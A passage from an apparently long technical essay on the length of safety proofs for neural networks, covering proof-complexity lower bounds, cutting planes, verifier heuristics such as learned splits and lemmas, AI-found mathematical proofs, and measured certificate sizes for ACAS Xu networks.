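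The same claim also has a proof with no splits. Since *x*₁ is at least 2 and *x*₂ is at most 1, *b*₁ is at least 1. The first ReLU is on, so *f*₁ is at least 1. Then *b*₂ is at most −2, so the second ReLU is off and *y* is 0. This method is called bound propagation because it carries lower and upper bounds forward through the network. Isac and colleagues allow such steps as lemmas in their certificates. The checker has a fixed list of rules for deducing bounds across a ReLU, and each lemma lists the rule and the earlier bounds it uses. The extra rules save only two splits here, but an extra rule can save far more.

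### A parity claim

In 1974 Robert Jeroslow described a claim that is obvious to a person but very hard to prove by splitting. If *n* is odd, no choice of zeros and ones satisfies 2(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) = *n*, because the left side is even and the right side is odd.

Branch-and-bound, the standard method in integer optimisation, splits on one variable at a time by setting it to 0 or 1. It lets the undecided variables take any value between 0 and 1, and closes a branch when even this looser problem has no solution. If a branch has set *a* variables to 1 and *z* variables to 0, the undecided variables can still bring the total to *n*/2 with fractions, unless *a* or *z* exceeds *n*/2. No branch can therefore close until (*n* + 1)/2 variables have the same value. *U-Examples* (2026) uses this argument to show that the tree must have at least 2^((*n*+1)/2) leaves, or about 2.25 × 10^15 for *n* = 101.

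The actual number is much larger, because most branches need more than 51 splits. Each branch corresponds to one possible course of a match that ends when a player has won 51 games, and there are "102 choose 51" of these, or about 4 × 10^29. Even with one symbol per leaf, a machine that writes a billion billion symbols a second would need nearly 13,000 years to write them out.

A single rounding step replaces the whole tree. Halving the equation gives *n*/2 as the sum of the variables. The sum is a whole number, so the bound of *n*/2 can be rounded down to (*n* − 1)/2, which contradicts the equation. An inequality obtained by this kind of rounding is a Chvátal–Gomory cut, and *Sample Complexity of Tree Search Configuration* (2021) shows that adding this one at the root makes the search stop immediately. A more flexible kind of split also keeps the tree small. For *n* = 101, if the first split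 is on whether the sum is at most 50 or at least 51, both cases are impossible and the tree has three nodes.

We can turn Jeroslow's claim into a safety claim about a network with inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

*P*(*x*) = −|2(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) − *n*| + (|*x*₁ − ½| − ½) + … + (|*x*ₙ − ½| − ½).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has one hidden layer of 2*n* + 2 ReLUs. No term is ever positive, and *P* is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the inputs sum to *n*/2. That is impossible when *n* is odd, so the claim that *P* is always negative is true for every odd *n*.

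A case-splitting certificate for this network has the same problem as Jeroslow's tree. At a leaf, the verifier replaces each undecided ReLU with linear bounds on its output. For the pair of ReLUs that compute |*x*ᵢ − ½|, those bounds allow the value ½ for every *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1, so an undecided input can be a fraction without penalty. After a split, *x*ᵢ is on one side of ½, and only the value 0 or 1 avoids a penalty. The tree must therefore have at least as many leaves as Jeroslow's. If the verifier also tightens its bounds between splits, it can skip the last split on each branch, but the tree still has about 10^29 leaves for *n* = 101.

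But the claim has a short proof that works for every odd *n*. Let *D* be the total distance from the inputs to their nearest values of 0 or 1. The input terms add up to −*D*. Rounding all the inputs changes twice their sum by at most 2*D*, and twice the rounded sum is even, so it differs from the odd number *n* by at least 1. So |2(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) − *n*| is at least 1 − 2*D*. If *D* is at least ½, the input terms alone make *P* at most −½. If *D* is smaller, *P* is at most −(1 − 2*D*) − *D* = *D* − 1, which is below −½.

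### Resolution, cutting planes and Frege systems

Complexity theorists have compared many proof systems in this way, usually on unsatisfiable formulas. In resolution, every line is a clause, and the only rule derives "*A* or *B*" from "*x* or *A*" and "not *x* or *B*". A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. A tree of splits on a formula's variables is a resolution proof that uses each derived clause only once. General resolution proofs can be shorter because they can use a derived clause many times.

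In the cutting planes system, every line is a linear inequality with whole-number coefficients, over variables that are 0 or 1. We may add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, or divide an inequality by a common factor of its coefficients and then round the constant. A Frege system is ordinary textbook logic, in which a line can be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Extended Frege also lets us name a long formula and use the name in later lines.

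The best-known test case is the pigeonhole principle, which states that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the size of resolution proofs of the principle grows at least exponentially with *n* (2^Ω(*n*)), as *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) recounts. The proofs are this long because resolution has no efficient way to do the counting that lets people see the principle is true.

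Cutting planes can express counting arguments. For one table, let *p*ᵢ be 1 if guest *i* sits there and 0 otherwise. The refusals give *p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ ≤ 1 for each pair. Adding the three inequalities for the first three guests gives 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃) ≤ 3, and halving and rounding down gives *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ ≤ 1. We can then add the other guests one at a time. Once we have *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ≤ 1, we add *k* − 1 copies of it to the *k* inequalities that pair the next guest with each of the first *k*. The result is *k*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ₊₁) ≤ 2*k* − 1, and dividing by *k* and rounding down gives *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ₊₁ ≤ 1.

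This takes about *n* rounding steps per table and about *n*² in total. Adding up the tables shows that at most *n* guests have seats, but each of the *n* + 1 guests needs one. Frege systems also have polynomial-size proofs of the principle. *The Weak Rank Principle* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs exist even in a restricted Frege system whose lines are shallow circuits with gates that count.

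Some other claims also require exponentially long cutting-plane proofs. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) uses this kind of result to derive lower bounds on the size of branch-and-bound trees that may split on any whole-number combination of variables, provided that the coefficients are not too large. The same paper describes an earlier result that these general trees need at least 2^*n*/*n* leaves for a shape called the cross-polytope. But describing that shape takes exponentially many inequalities, so the tree is not exponentially larger than the problem.

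*Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) reports that every earlier superpolynomial bound for general trees had some such caveat. It proves a sub-exponential bound, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) proves an exponential worst-case bound for general trees on a less artificial problem, from production planning. It also notes that two older families of examples require exponentially large trees when each split uses a single variable, but have general trees of polynomial size.

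For Frege systems, researchers have proved strong lower bounds only by restricting the lines of the proof. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that the pigeonhole principle has no polynomial-size proof in a Frege system whose lines are circuits of constant depth. *AC^0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove that Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds are Hard* (2025) places this result among the first steps in the field. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) gives Johan Håstad's bound as the best current version, under which proofs with lines of depth *d* have size at least exp(Ω(*n*^(1/(4*d*−2)))). The exponent shrinks as *d* increases, so the bound is weaker for more expressive lines.

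Progress beyond this is slow, though AI has begun to contribute. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) describes Braun's AI-assisted result as a breakthrough. He proved an exponential lower bound on proof length, the first superpolynomial one, for a version of resolution whose clauses contain parity equations instead of single literals.

| Proof system | What a line can contain | Strongest kind of unconditional lower bound |
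|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A clause | Exponential |
| Resolution over parities | Parity equations joined by "or" | Exponential |
| Cutting planes | A linear inequality | Exponential |
| Frege with constant depth | A shallow circuit | Exponential in a power of *n* |
| Frege with constant depth and parity gates | A shallow circuit that can also test parity | None for general depth |
| Frege | Any formula | None above polynomial |
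| Extended Frege | Any circuit | None above polynomial |

Garlík and colleagues describe proving a superpolynomial lower bound on proof length for Frege as a long-standing open problem, and note that researchers lack one even for Frege restricted to shallow circuits with parity gates. *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026) obtains bounds for that restricted system only under an unproved condition. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) states the Krajíček–Razborov conjecture, which says that, for any function, extended Frege has no polynomial-size proof that the function needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Formulas that express such statements are candidates for hard formulas, and they are hard for extended Frege if the conjecture is true.

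### Changing the system

A lower bound for one system therefore limits only a prover that must use that system. If a proof by cases would need an exponentially large tree, the prover can try cutting planes, introduce a lemma about sums, or write the proof in a language such as Lean that allows ordinary mathematical reasoning. A checker can accept the new steps if there is good reason to believe they are sound. For example, somebody could prove once in Lean that the rounding rule never derives a false inequality from true ones. Every later certificate could then use the rule, and each could be exponentially shorter as a result.

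Adding axioms has much the same effect. *The Proof Analysis Problem* considers extended Frege with an extra set of axioms, which must be true formulas that a program can quickly recognise. For any proof system, there is a set of such axioms that lets extended Frege prove everything that system proves, with at most a polynomial increase in proof length. These axioms state, for each formula size, that the other system proves only true formulas of that size. As with adding a single claim, a developer can safely use such axioms only if she already has good reason to believe them.

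The Cook–Reckhow limit still applies to every efficiently checkable system, including Lean and extended Frege with any of these axioms, but the theorem doesn't identify which claims are hard for each system. A critic may be able to prove that a particular family of claims about networks is hard for resolution or cutting planes. Arguing that it is hard for Frege or anything stronger requires a conjecture, because the known methods for proving lower bounds don't work for systems that strong.

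### Verifiers with stronger steps

Some verifiers already go beyond splitting by giving each undecided ReLU a variable *z* that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. This turns verification into an integer optimisation problem, so the verifier can use cutting planes. In the parity network, let *z*ᵢ be the variable for the ReLU that is on when *x*ᵢ is above ½. If we assume *P* is at least 0, linear arithmetic gives *x*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ for every input, so 2(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ) = *n*, and one rounding step then gives the contradiction.

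The verifier GCP-CROWN gets cuts, including ones that depend on rounding, from a general-purpose optimisation program. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports that on larger networks this program may return no cuts before time runs out. The paper's own method derives cuts from the verifier's search. Suppose the verifier has proved the claim for the case in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off. Then no counterexample can have both off, so the verifier can add *z*₁ + *z*₃ ≥ 1 to every other branch. An ordinary search discards this information when it closes the branch.

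The method also tries to strengthen each cut by removing units from it. If ReLU 3 being off is enough to prove the claim, the cut becomes *z*₃ ≥ 1, which eliminates twice as many cases. Zhou and colleagues report that their method consistently lets the verifier prove more claims, including on networks too large for the earlier approach. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2024 competition for neural network verifiers.

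Each of these cuts is a clause about which units are on, and the verifier can use it in many branches, as in resolution. This improves on a tree, but deriving these cuts involves no rounding. On the parity network with 101 inputs, each of the first cuts would exclude only the case where a particular set of about fifty inputs all have the same value, and there are very many such sets.

Another approach is to bound several units together. The toy network from the introduction outputs max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), and the claim is that its output never exceeds 1 for *x* between −10 and 10. If the verifier bounds each ReLU separately, the best linear upper bound on the first is (*x* + 10)/2, and the linear lower bounds on the second are 0 and *x* − 1. At *x* = 1 these bounds allow an output of 5½, so the verifier has to split. The joint bound max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1) ≤ 1 proves the claim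 without a split.

Researchers call the limit on bounds for separate units the convex relaxation barrier. Joint bounds avoid it but take much longer to compute. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute them only for a few units, chosen with the heuristics that verifiers use to decide where to split. In tests on networks that classify handwritten digits, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries with this method than the basic version did, and took 17% less time.

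Splitting remains useful alongside these steps. *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization – II* (2020) constructs a problem that can be solved by splitting on single variables in a tree of *n* + 2 nodes, while cuts that involve at most half of the variables make no progress. It seems sensible for a verifier to have both splitting and cuts.

A certificate has to justify the stronger steps it uses. If a cut comes from a closed branch, the proof for that branch justifies it. For a joint bound on two ReLUs, a small tree that splits only those two would be enough. A cut from an external program is harder to justify, because the program has to record the inequalities it combined and rounded, or else the checker has to accept the cut without proof.

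### Does every complete verifier need exponential time?

A verifier is complete if it eventually gives the right answer for every claim. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states that for some families of networks, any complete verifier must take time exponential in the number of ReLUs, and that this limit comes from the problem class rather than from one method. If the paper had proved this lower bound, it would also have proved that P and NP differ, because if P equals NP, some complete verifier runs in polynomial time.

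The supporting theorem is much narrower. It concerns a verifier "that is forced to resolve the affine partition", meaning one that must go through the linear pieces of the network's function individually. That may fairly describe a verifier that only splits cases, but it does not describe one that can prove a lemma about many pieces at once.

The proof of the narrower theorem also has a gap. It uses a one-input network whose output is a sawtooth with 2^*s* linear pieces, minus a constant threshold. Gokavarapu and colleagues argue that if a verifier leaves one piece unchecked, a slight change to the threshold could make the output positive on that piece while leaving the others the same. But all the pieces share the threshold, so changing it moves them all.

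The sawtooth has a very short safety proof. One standard way to build it uses the function *t*(*x*) = 2 max(0, *x*) − 4 max(0, *x* − ½), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = ½ and falls back to 0 at *x* = 1. Composing *s* copies of *t* gives a network with 2*s* ReLUs and 2^*s* linear pieces between 0 and 1. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, we only need to show for each layer that *t* maps any number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1.

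Bound propagation finds this proof without splits, even if it bounds each ReLU separately. For *x* between 0 and 1, the first ReLU equals *x*, and the second is at most *x*/2 and at least the larger of 0 and *x* − ½. So *t*(*x*) is at least 2*x* − 2*x* = 0 and at most 1. With a hundred layers, the proof has a hundred steps, although there are about 10^30 pieces. If the claim is that the output stays below some number less than 1, the input 2^(−*s*) is a counterexample, since the output there is exactly 1. A complete verifier can therefore handle this whole family in about *s* steps.

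Gokavarapu and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict the kinds of model they use or accept methods that sometimes fail to prove a true claim. That may still be good advice, but the theorem does not show that these are the only options.

A correct version of the exponential-time claim would need an assumption, usually the exponential time hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by its AI system that this hypothesis is false. The result is an algorithm that decides in subexponential time whether formulas with three literals per clause are satisfiable, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Lean has checked a version with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi,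 who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams.

An earlier case gives some reason to wait for the review. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* cites this as an example of the problems mathematicians have had with such results. For the exponential time hypothesis, such a mismatch would matter less than an error in the Lean statement of the theorem.

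If the result holds, a record of the algorithm's run on an unsatisfiable formula is a proof of subexponential length that a checker can follow step by step. The nondeterministic exponential time hypothesis would then also be false. The conclusion that some networks need proofs exponential in the number of their ReLUs in every proof system was based on that hypothesis, and it would be false for the networks built from three-literal formulas. The exponential upper bound on proof length that Cook and Reckhow described in 1979 would no longer be the best one known.

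The result would not immediately give every network a proof whose length is subexponential in the number of ReLUs, because translating a general network into a formula can produce far more variables than the network has ReLUs. Subexponential proofs can also be very long. For example, 2^√*n* is subexponential, but at *n* = 10,000 it equals 2^100, the length of the certificate that would take about 40,000 years to write.

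Premise 2 depends only on the assumption that NP and coNP differ, which the new algorithm does not affect. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP, though it may provide methods for doing so. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether NP and coNP differ.

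## What better AI can change: the cost of finding a proof

Moving to a stronger proof system can make the shortest proof of a claim exponentially shorter. But once a developer has chosen the claim and the system, that length is fixed, and a better prover can only reduce the work needed to find a proof. How much this helps depends on how long the shortest proof is.

### Searching for a proof and writing it out

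Let *s* be the length in bits of the shortest proof. The table compares the number of steps needed for blind search, for an ideal prover, and for writing the proof out, which every prover must do. An ideal prover might need only a power of *s*, say *s*² steps. The table covers a very short proof and a very long one, and gives times for a processor that takes a billion steps a second.

| | *s* = 50 | *s* = 10^15 |
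|---|---|---|
| Blind search, 2^*s* steps | About 10^15 steps (13 days) | A number of steps with about 300 trillion digits |
| Ideal prover, *s*² steps | 2,500 steps (a few microseconds) | 10^30 steps (about 30 trillion years) |
| Writing the proof, *s* steps | 50 steps | 10^15 steps (12 days) |

A better prover cuts the time to find a 50-bit proof, which is only about six characters long, from days to microseconds. The advantage grows quickly with proof length. An ideal prover can find a thousand-bit proof in a million steps, while blind search is infeasible at that length.

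Writing the long proof takes about as many steps as blind search for the short one. Storing its 125 terabytes is inconvenient but possible, and several machines could share the work. But a prover that needs *s*² steps would never finish, so at this length, finding the proof must take hardly more steps than writing it. The certificate of 2^100 symbols from the introduction would take too long even to write, however good the prover is.

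### Why no algorithm finds every short proof

The middle row of the table assumes an ideal prover, and there is good reason to think that no actual prover matches it on every claim. The question goes back to *The Gödel Letter* (1956), in which Gödel put a mathematical problem to John von Neumann. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that one of its questions can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem.

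Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a formula of first-order logic, which includes "for all" and "there exists", has a proof of *k* symbols. He claimed that the number of steps the machine needs must grow at least in proportion to *k*. He also asked how far we can improve on "simple exhaustive search" for finite combinatorial problems in general (Peter Clote's translation, quoted in *godels lost letter*, 2009).

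Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved Gödel's claim and showed that even a nondeterministic machine cannot always decide the question in fewer than about *k*/log *k* steps. So even with perfect guessing, the decision can still take close to *k* steps, much as in the last row of the table. Buss also proved that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether a short proof exists.

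A developer would probably accept a proof somewhat longer than the shortest. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest proof. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that resolution is not automatable unless P equals NP. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas with resolution proofs of polynomial length from formulas with none of subexponential length.

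*The Proof Analysis Problem* gives a short route to the first of these results. Suppose that we want to know whether a formula *F* with *n* variables is satisfiable, and that some algorithm automates resolution. We can then proceed as follows:

1. Write a second formula, *G*, which states that *F* has a resolution refutation of length at most *n*². (A refutation is a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.)
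2. If *F* is satisfiable, *G* is false, and resolution can refute *G* briefly. The refutation starts from the last line of the supposed refutation of *F*, which is the empty clause, and traces back through lines that a satisfying assignment makes false. It ends at a clause of *F*, which the assignment makes true, so there is a contradiction.
3. Run the automating algorithm on *G*. If it finds no refutation within the time that step 2 allows, *F* is unsatisfiable.
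4. If it does find one, we still have to check *F*, because *G* can be false for another reason: *F* may be unsatisfiable and have only long refutations. For resolution, a polynomial-time procedure can tell from the refutation of *G* which case holds.

Together these steps would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. According to *The Proof Analysis Problem*, the same route is highly unlikely to work for strong proof systems, because it needs the procedure in step 4. *Failure of Feasible Disjunction Property for k-DNF Resolution* (2020) extends the hardness result to a system somewhat stronger than resolution, where a line can join small "and" statements with "or".

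An AI system is an algorithm, so these theorems apply to it. It may make random choices, and its weights store the results of a long training computation. Neither feature should let it find every short proof quickly, but ruling this out requires assumptions somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Complexity theorists widely believe these stronger assumptions too.

But the theorems show only that every fast algorithm fails on some formulas. Atserias and Müller note that most modern satisfiability solvers use resolution. Engineers rely on these solvers every day because formulas in practice usually have structure that a solver can exploit. A prover could similarly learn which splits tend to close branches quickly in a particular network, or recognise that a claim is about parity and try a lemma about sums.

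If P equaled NP, both obstacles would disappear. NP would then equal coNP, so some proof system would have a polynomial-size proof of every true safety claim. A prover could also find each proof quickly, one bit at a time. At each step, it would check whether any proof of at most *k* bits starts with the bits written so far followed by 0, then write 0 if one does and 1 if none does. Each check is an NP problem, so it would take polynomial time, and the prover would need at most about *k* checks. But few complexity theorists expect P to equal NP, and even a polynomial-time algorithm would be useless in practice if it took *n*^100 steps.

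### Learned splits in network verifiers

A verifier that splits cases builds its certificate as it searches, because each branch it closes becomes a leaf of the proof tree. The search therefore takes computation roughly proportional to the size of the tree, which may be far larger than the smallest tree that proves the claim. Better choices of splits can shrink the tree toward that minimum but not below it.

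*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a small example of why the order of splits matters. The network outputs −max(0, 2*x*₁) + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), with *x*₁ between −1 and 1 and *x*₂ between 0 and 1, and outputs of −0.5 or less are forbidden. If the verifier splits on the first ReLU, *x*₁ is at most 0 in the off case, so the second ReLU is off too, the output is 0 and the branch closes. If the verifier splits on the second ReLU instead, neither branch closes, because both allow forbidden outputs.

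Verifiers normally choose splits by a fixed rule. Swisa and Katz trained a model to choose them by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. At each node, the model uses the bounds on every undecided ReLU, each one's scores under existing rules, and the depth of the search to pick a ReLU and the state to try first. Once the verifier has finished the subtree below that split, the model receives a penalty equal to the number of splits made there divided by 2^*k* − 1, the number in a full tree over the *k* ReLUs that were undecided. Training from scratch did not work, so they first trained the model to imitate the existing rules and then used reinforcement learning.

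The learned rule was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the claims. On the rest, the learned rule cut the average time by as much as 56.20% compared with the weakest fixed rule, but by only about 10% in one test and about 6% in the other compared with the best. In the larger test, it ran out of time on 122 claims, compared with 144 for the best fixed rule. In both tests, another rule needed fewer iterations of the verifier's main loop, so the results are not evidence that the learned rule finds shorter certificates.

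Another approach is to try several splits before committing to one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds this to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and reports consistent speed-ups, with up to 57% more instances solved.

### Lemmas, and conflicts that carry over

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) uses similar trials to collect lemmas. Before the search starts, the verifier fixes each undecided ReLU first on and then off, and runs a quick bound calculation each time. If the on state leads to a contradiction, that ReLU is off at every possible counterexample. If the on state instead forces another ReLU off, the verifier records that implication. A satisfiability solver then combines these lemmas at every node and closes branches that contradict them. The lemmas also help shorten cuts by showing which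 units in them are unnecessary.

| Verifier | Test | Claims proved before | Claims proved with lemmas | Average number of search states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Aircraft collision avoidance | 99 | 124 | 1,724 before, 795 after |
| Marabou | Handwritten digits | 102 | 137 | 16 before, 13 after |
| Marabou | Language processing | 242 | 266 | 3,983 before, 2,309 after |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR images, network A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 2,447 before, 1,583 after |
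| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR images, network A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 4,434 before, 2,713 after |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR images, network B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 9,096 before, 2,652 after |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet images | 131 | 135 | 1,684 before, 1,763 after |

The gains are large for Marabou and small for α,β-CROWN, which was already strong on these tests. On the language networks, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples than before. Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, since the lemmas change the order in which the verifier explores the cases. The average search became smaller in all but one of the tests, although the averages with and without the lemmas cover slightly different sets of solved problems. We would expect smaller searches if the lemmas shorten the certificates, because the verifier can use each lemma in many branches.

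Developers often check several related claims about one network, and a verifier can reuse facts it proved for one claim when checking the next. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample to the first claim has ReLU 4 on and ReLU 9 off. This is also true of the next claim if that claim forbids the same outputs over a subset of the inputs, because any counterexample to it would also be a counterexample to the first. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores such facts, called conflicts, and reuses them whenever this condition holds.

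One test measured how far every pixel of a digit image could change without changing the network's answer. The verifier tried one distance after another, and each trial could reuse conflicts from trials with larger distances. The average time per image fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Another test used a spacecraft docking controller. When a claim was too hard, the verifier divided the input region in half and passed its conflicts on to both halves. This reduced the average time from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92 times.

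Some methods save time without shortening the certificate. At each node a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the network is safe, and it can close the branch once the bound is positive. The bound usually rises with each split. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use this trend to skip nodes. If the bound is −4 at the root and −3 after two splits, it is rising by ½ per split and should reach 0 after eight. The verifier therefore goes straight to the node with eight splits and corrects the estimate from there. This cut verification time by an average of 17.0% to 29.2%, depending on the network, but in the worst case it took 16.7% longer. Every path still has to end at a leaf where the bound proves the claim, so the certificate may contain as many cases as before.

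These gains are useful, but most of the speed-ups are less than twofold. In a full tree, each additional undecided ReLU doubles the number of leaves, so a twofold speed-up lets a verifier handle only one more in the same time. In practice, verifiers rarely build full trees, and a modest speed-up can let them settle many more claims within the time limit. On the parity network, however, no splitting rule could help, because even the smallest tree is enormous.

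### AI-found proofs in mathematics

AI systems have improved much more at finding mathematical proofs. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then entered newer models, which had some help from human experts, and believed that at least five of the models' attempts were probably correct.

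In October OpenAI published the roughly 720 manuscripts mentioned in the introduction. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. The release included claimed solutions to well-known problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

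The proofs need checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised another fourteen, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share of results with Lean proofs was still about 42% at the end of November. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

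Another of OpenAI's results shows how much harder review can be without a formal proof. The company says its model has produced a 1,147-page proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding the proof back until they are convinced it is correct. Proof-checking software could easily process a formal proof of that length.

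All this is good evidence that AI systems are increasingly able to find a short proof when one exists, even where people have failed for decades. It also suggests that they can invent the kind of lemma that makes a proof short. A prover that works in Lean can use any mathematical argument, and nobody has shown that safety proofs have to be long in a proof system that strong. This weakens any argument that safety proofs are out of reach because people cannot find them.

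OpenAI's results are much weaker evidence about how long safety proofs are. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so most of these proofs can't be longer than a computer can write in a few hours. Problems whose shortest proofs are far longer would be among the failures, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Infobae reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the model failed to solve thousands of problems, and that Sutherland has called on the company to publish them. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems it solved, which would make the selection effect even stronger.

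Mathematicians can choose their problems. They tend to work on statements they have some reason to believe, and if they can't prove one, they can turn to another. A developer needs a proof of one particular claim about the system she wants to deploy. That claim includes every weight of the network, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that it has a short proof. If the prover fails on it, success on other claims doesn't help her. A fairer test would fix a set of safety claims about trained networks in advance and count how many of the true ones a prover could certify.

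### What a failed search tells us

Kang and Kim describe a prover and its checker as a loop in which a proposer supplies candidates and the checker tests each one in turn. Let *Y* be the set of problems for which some candidate passes the test. Here a problem is a safety claim and a candidate is a possible certificate, so *Y* is the set of claims that have a valid certificate. The loop has a budget of candidates for each problem. It outputs "yes" as soon as a candidate passes, and "no" if the budget runs out first.

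Their Proposer Independence result applies to any proposer that a computer can run. It has three main parts:

- A "yes" is always correct.
- If no program can decide which problems are in *Y*, then the loop wrongly answers "no" to infinitely many problems in *Y*.
- If the loop has no budget and the proposer eventually tries every string, it finds a passing candidate for each problem in *Y* and runs forever on all other problems.

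To prove the second part, suppose the loop wrongly answered "no" to only finitely many problems. We could list those problems in a table and write a program that checks the table first and runs the loop on everything else. That program would always be right about *Y*, which contradicts our assumption that no program can be. The argument requires only that the proposer be a program, so it applies equally to one that lists strings in alphabetical order and one that has learned from every proof ever written.

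A better proposer therefore changes the order in which the checker receives candidates, so it finds more certificates within a given budget, but it does not change which questions the checker can settle. The first part of the result requires a sound checker. Lean's developers have fixed the kernel flaws that AI helped to find, according to the release notes for versions 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) and 4.34.0.

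Like the other undecidability results in the introduction, the second part doesn't apply directly to a network that runs for a fixed number of steps on inputs of limited size. But the same table argument gives a version for provers with limited time. Buss showed that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most *k* symbols is NP-complete. If a polynomial-time prover wrongly answered "no" in only finitely many cases, adding a table of those cases would give a polynomial-time program that always answered correctly, so P would equal NP. Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time prover therefore misses infinitely many short proofs. This also holds for safety claims in any proof system for which the corresponding question is NP-complete.

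If a developer's prover finds neither a certificate nor a counterexample, the claim may be false, it may be true but have only very long proofs, or it may have a short proof that the prover missed. In mathematics such a failure wastes only time, because nobody takes it to show that a statement has no proof. Kang and Kim point out that people in security do rely on failed searches, since they treat a system as safe when nobody has found an attack. A stronger prover is less likely to miss a short proof or a counterexample, but the developer can't say how much less likely without an estimate of how often it misses them.

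## Certificate sizes measured on trained networks

The length of any certificate a prover finds is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, while a failed search leaves the shortest length unknown. Researchers have measured case-splitting certificates on trained networks with 32 to 1,750 ReLUs and found them far shorter than the worst-case length.

### Certificates for aircraft collision avoidance

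The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, so 300 ReLUs in all. In 2022 Isac and colleagues tested four safety claims on each of 45 such networks, which makes 180 claims. Marabou found 113 to be true and wrote a certificate for each. The certificates had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per certificate.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, and accepted 97 of the 113 certificates in full. Most of the other 16 had only a few bad leaves. The likely cause is rounding. Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the vector it writes at a leaf can fail to give a contradiction. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved every one contradictory in under 20 seconds. All 113 claims therefore seem to be true, although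 Marabou's proofs of 16 of them had errors.

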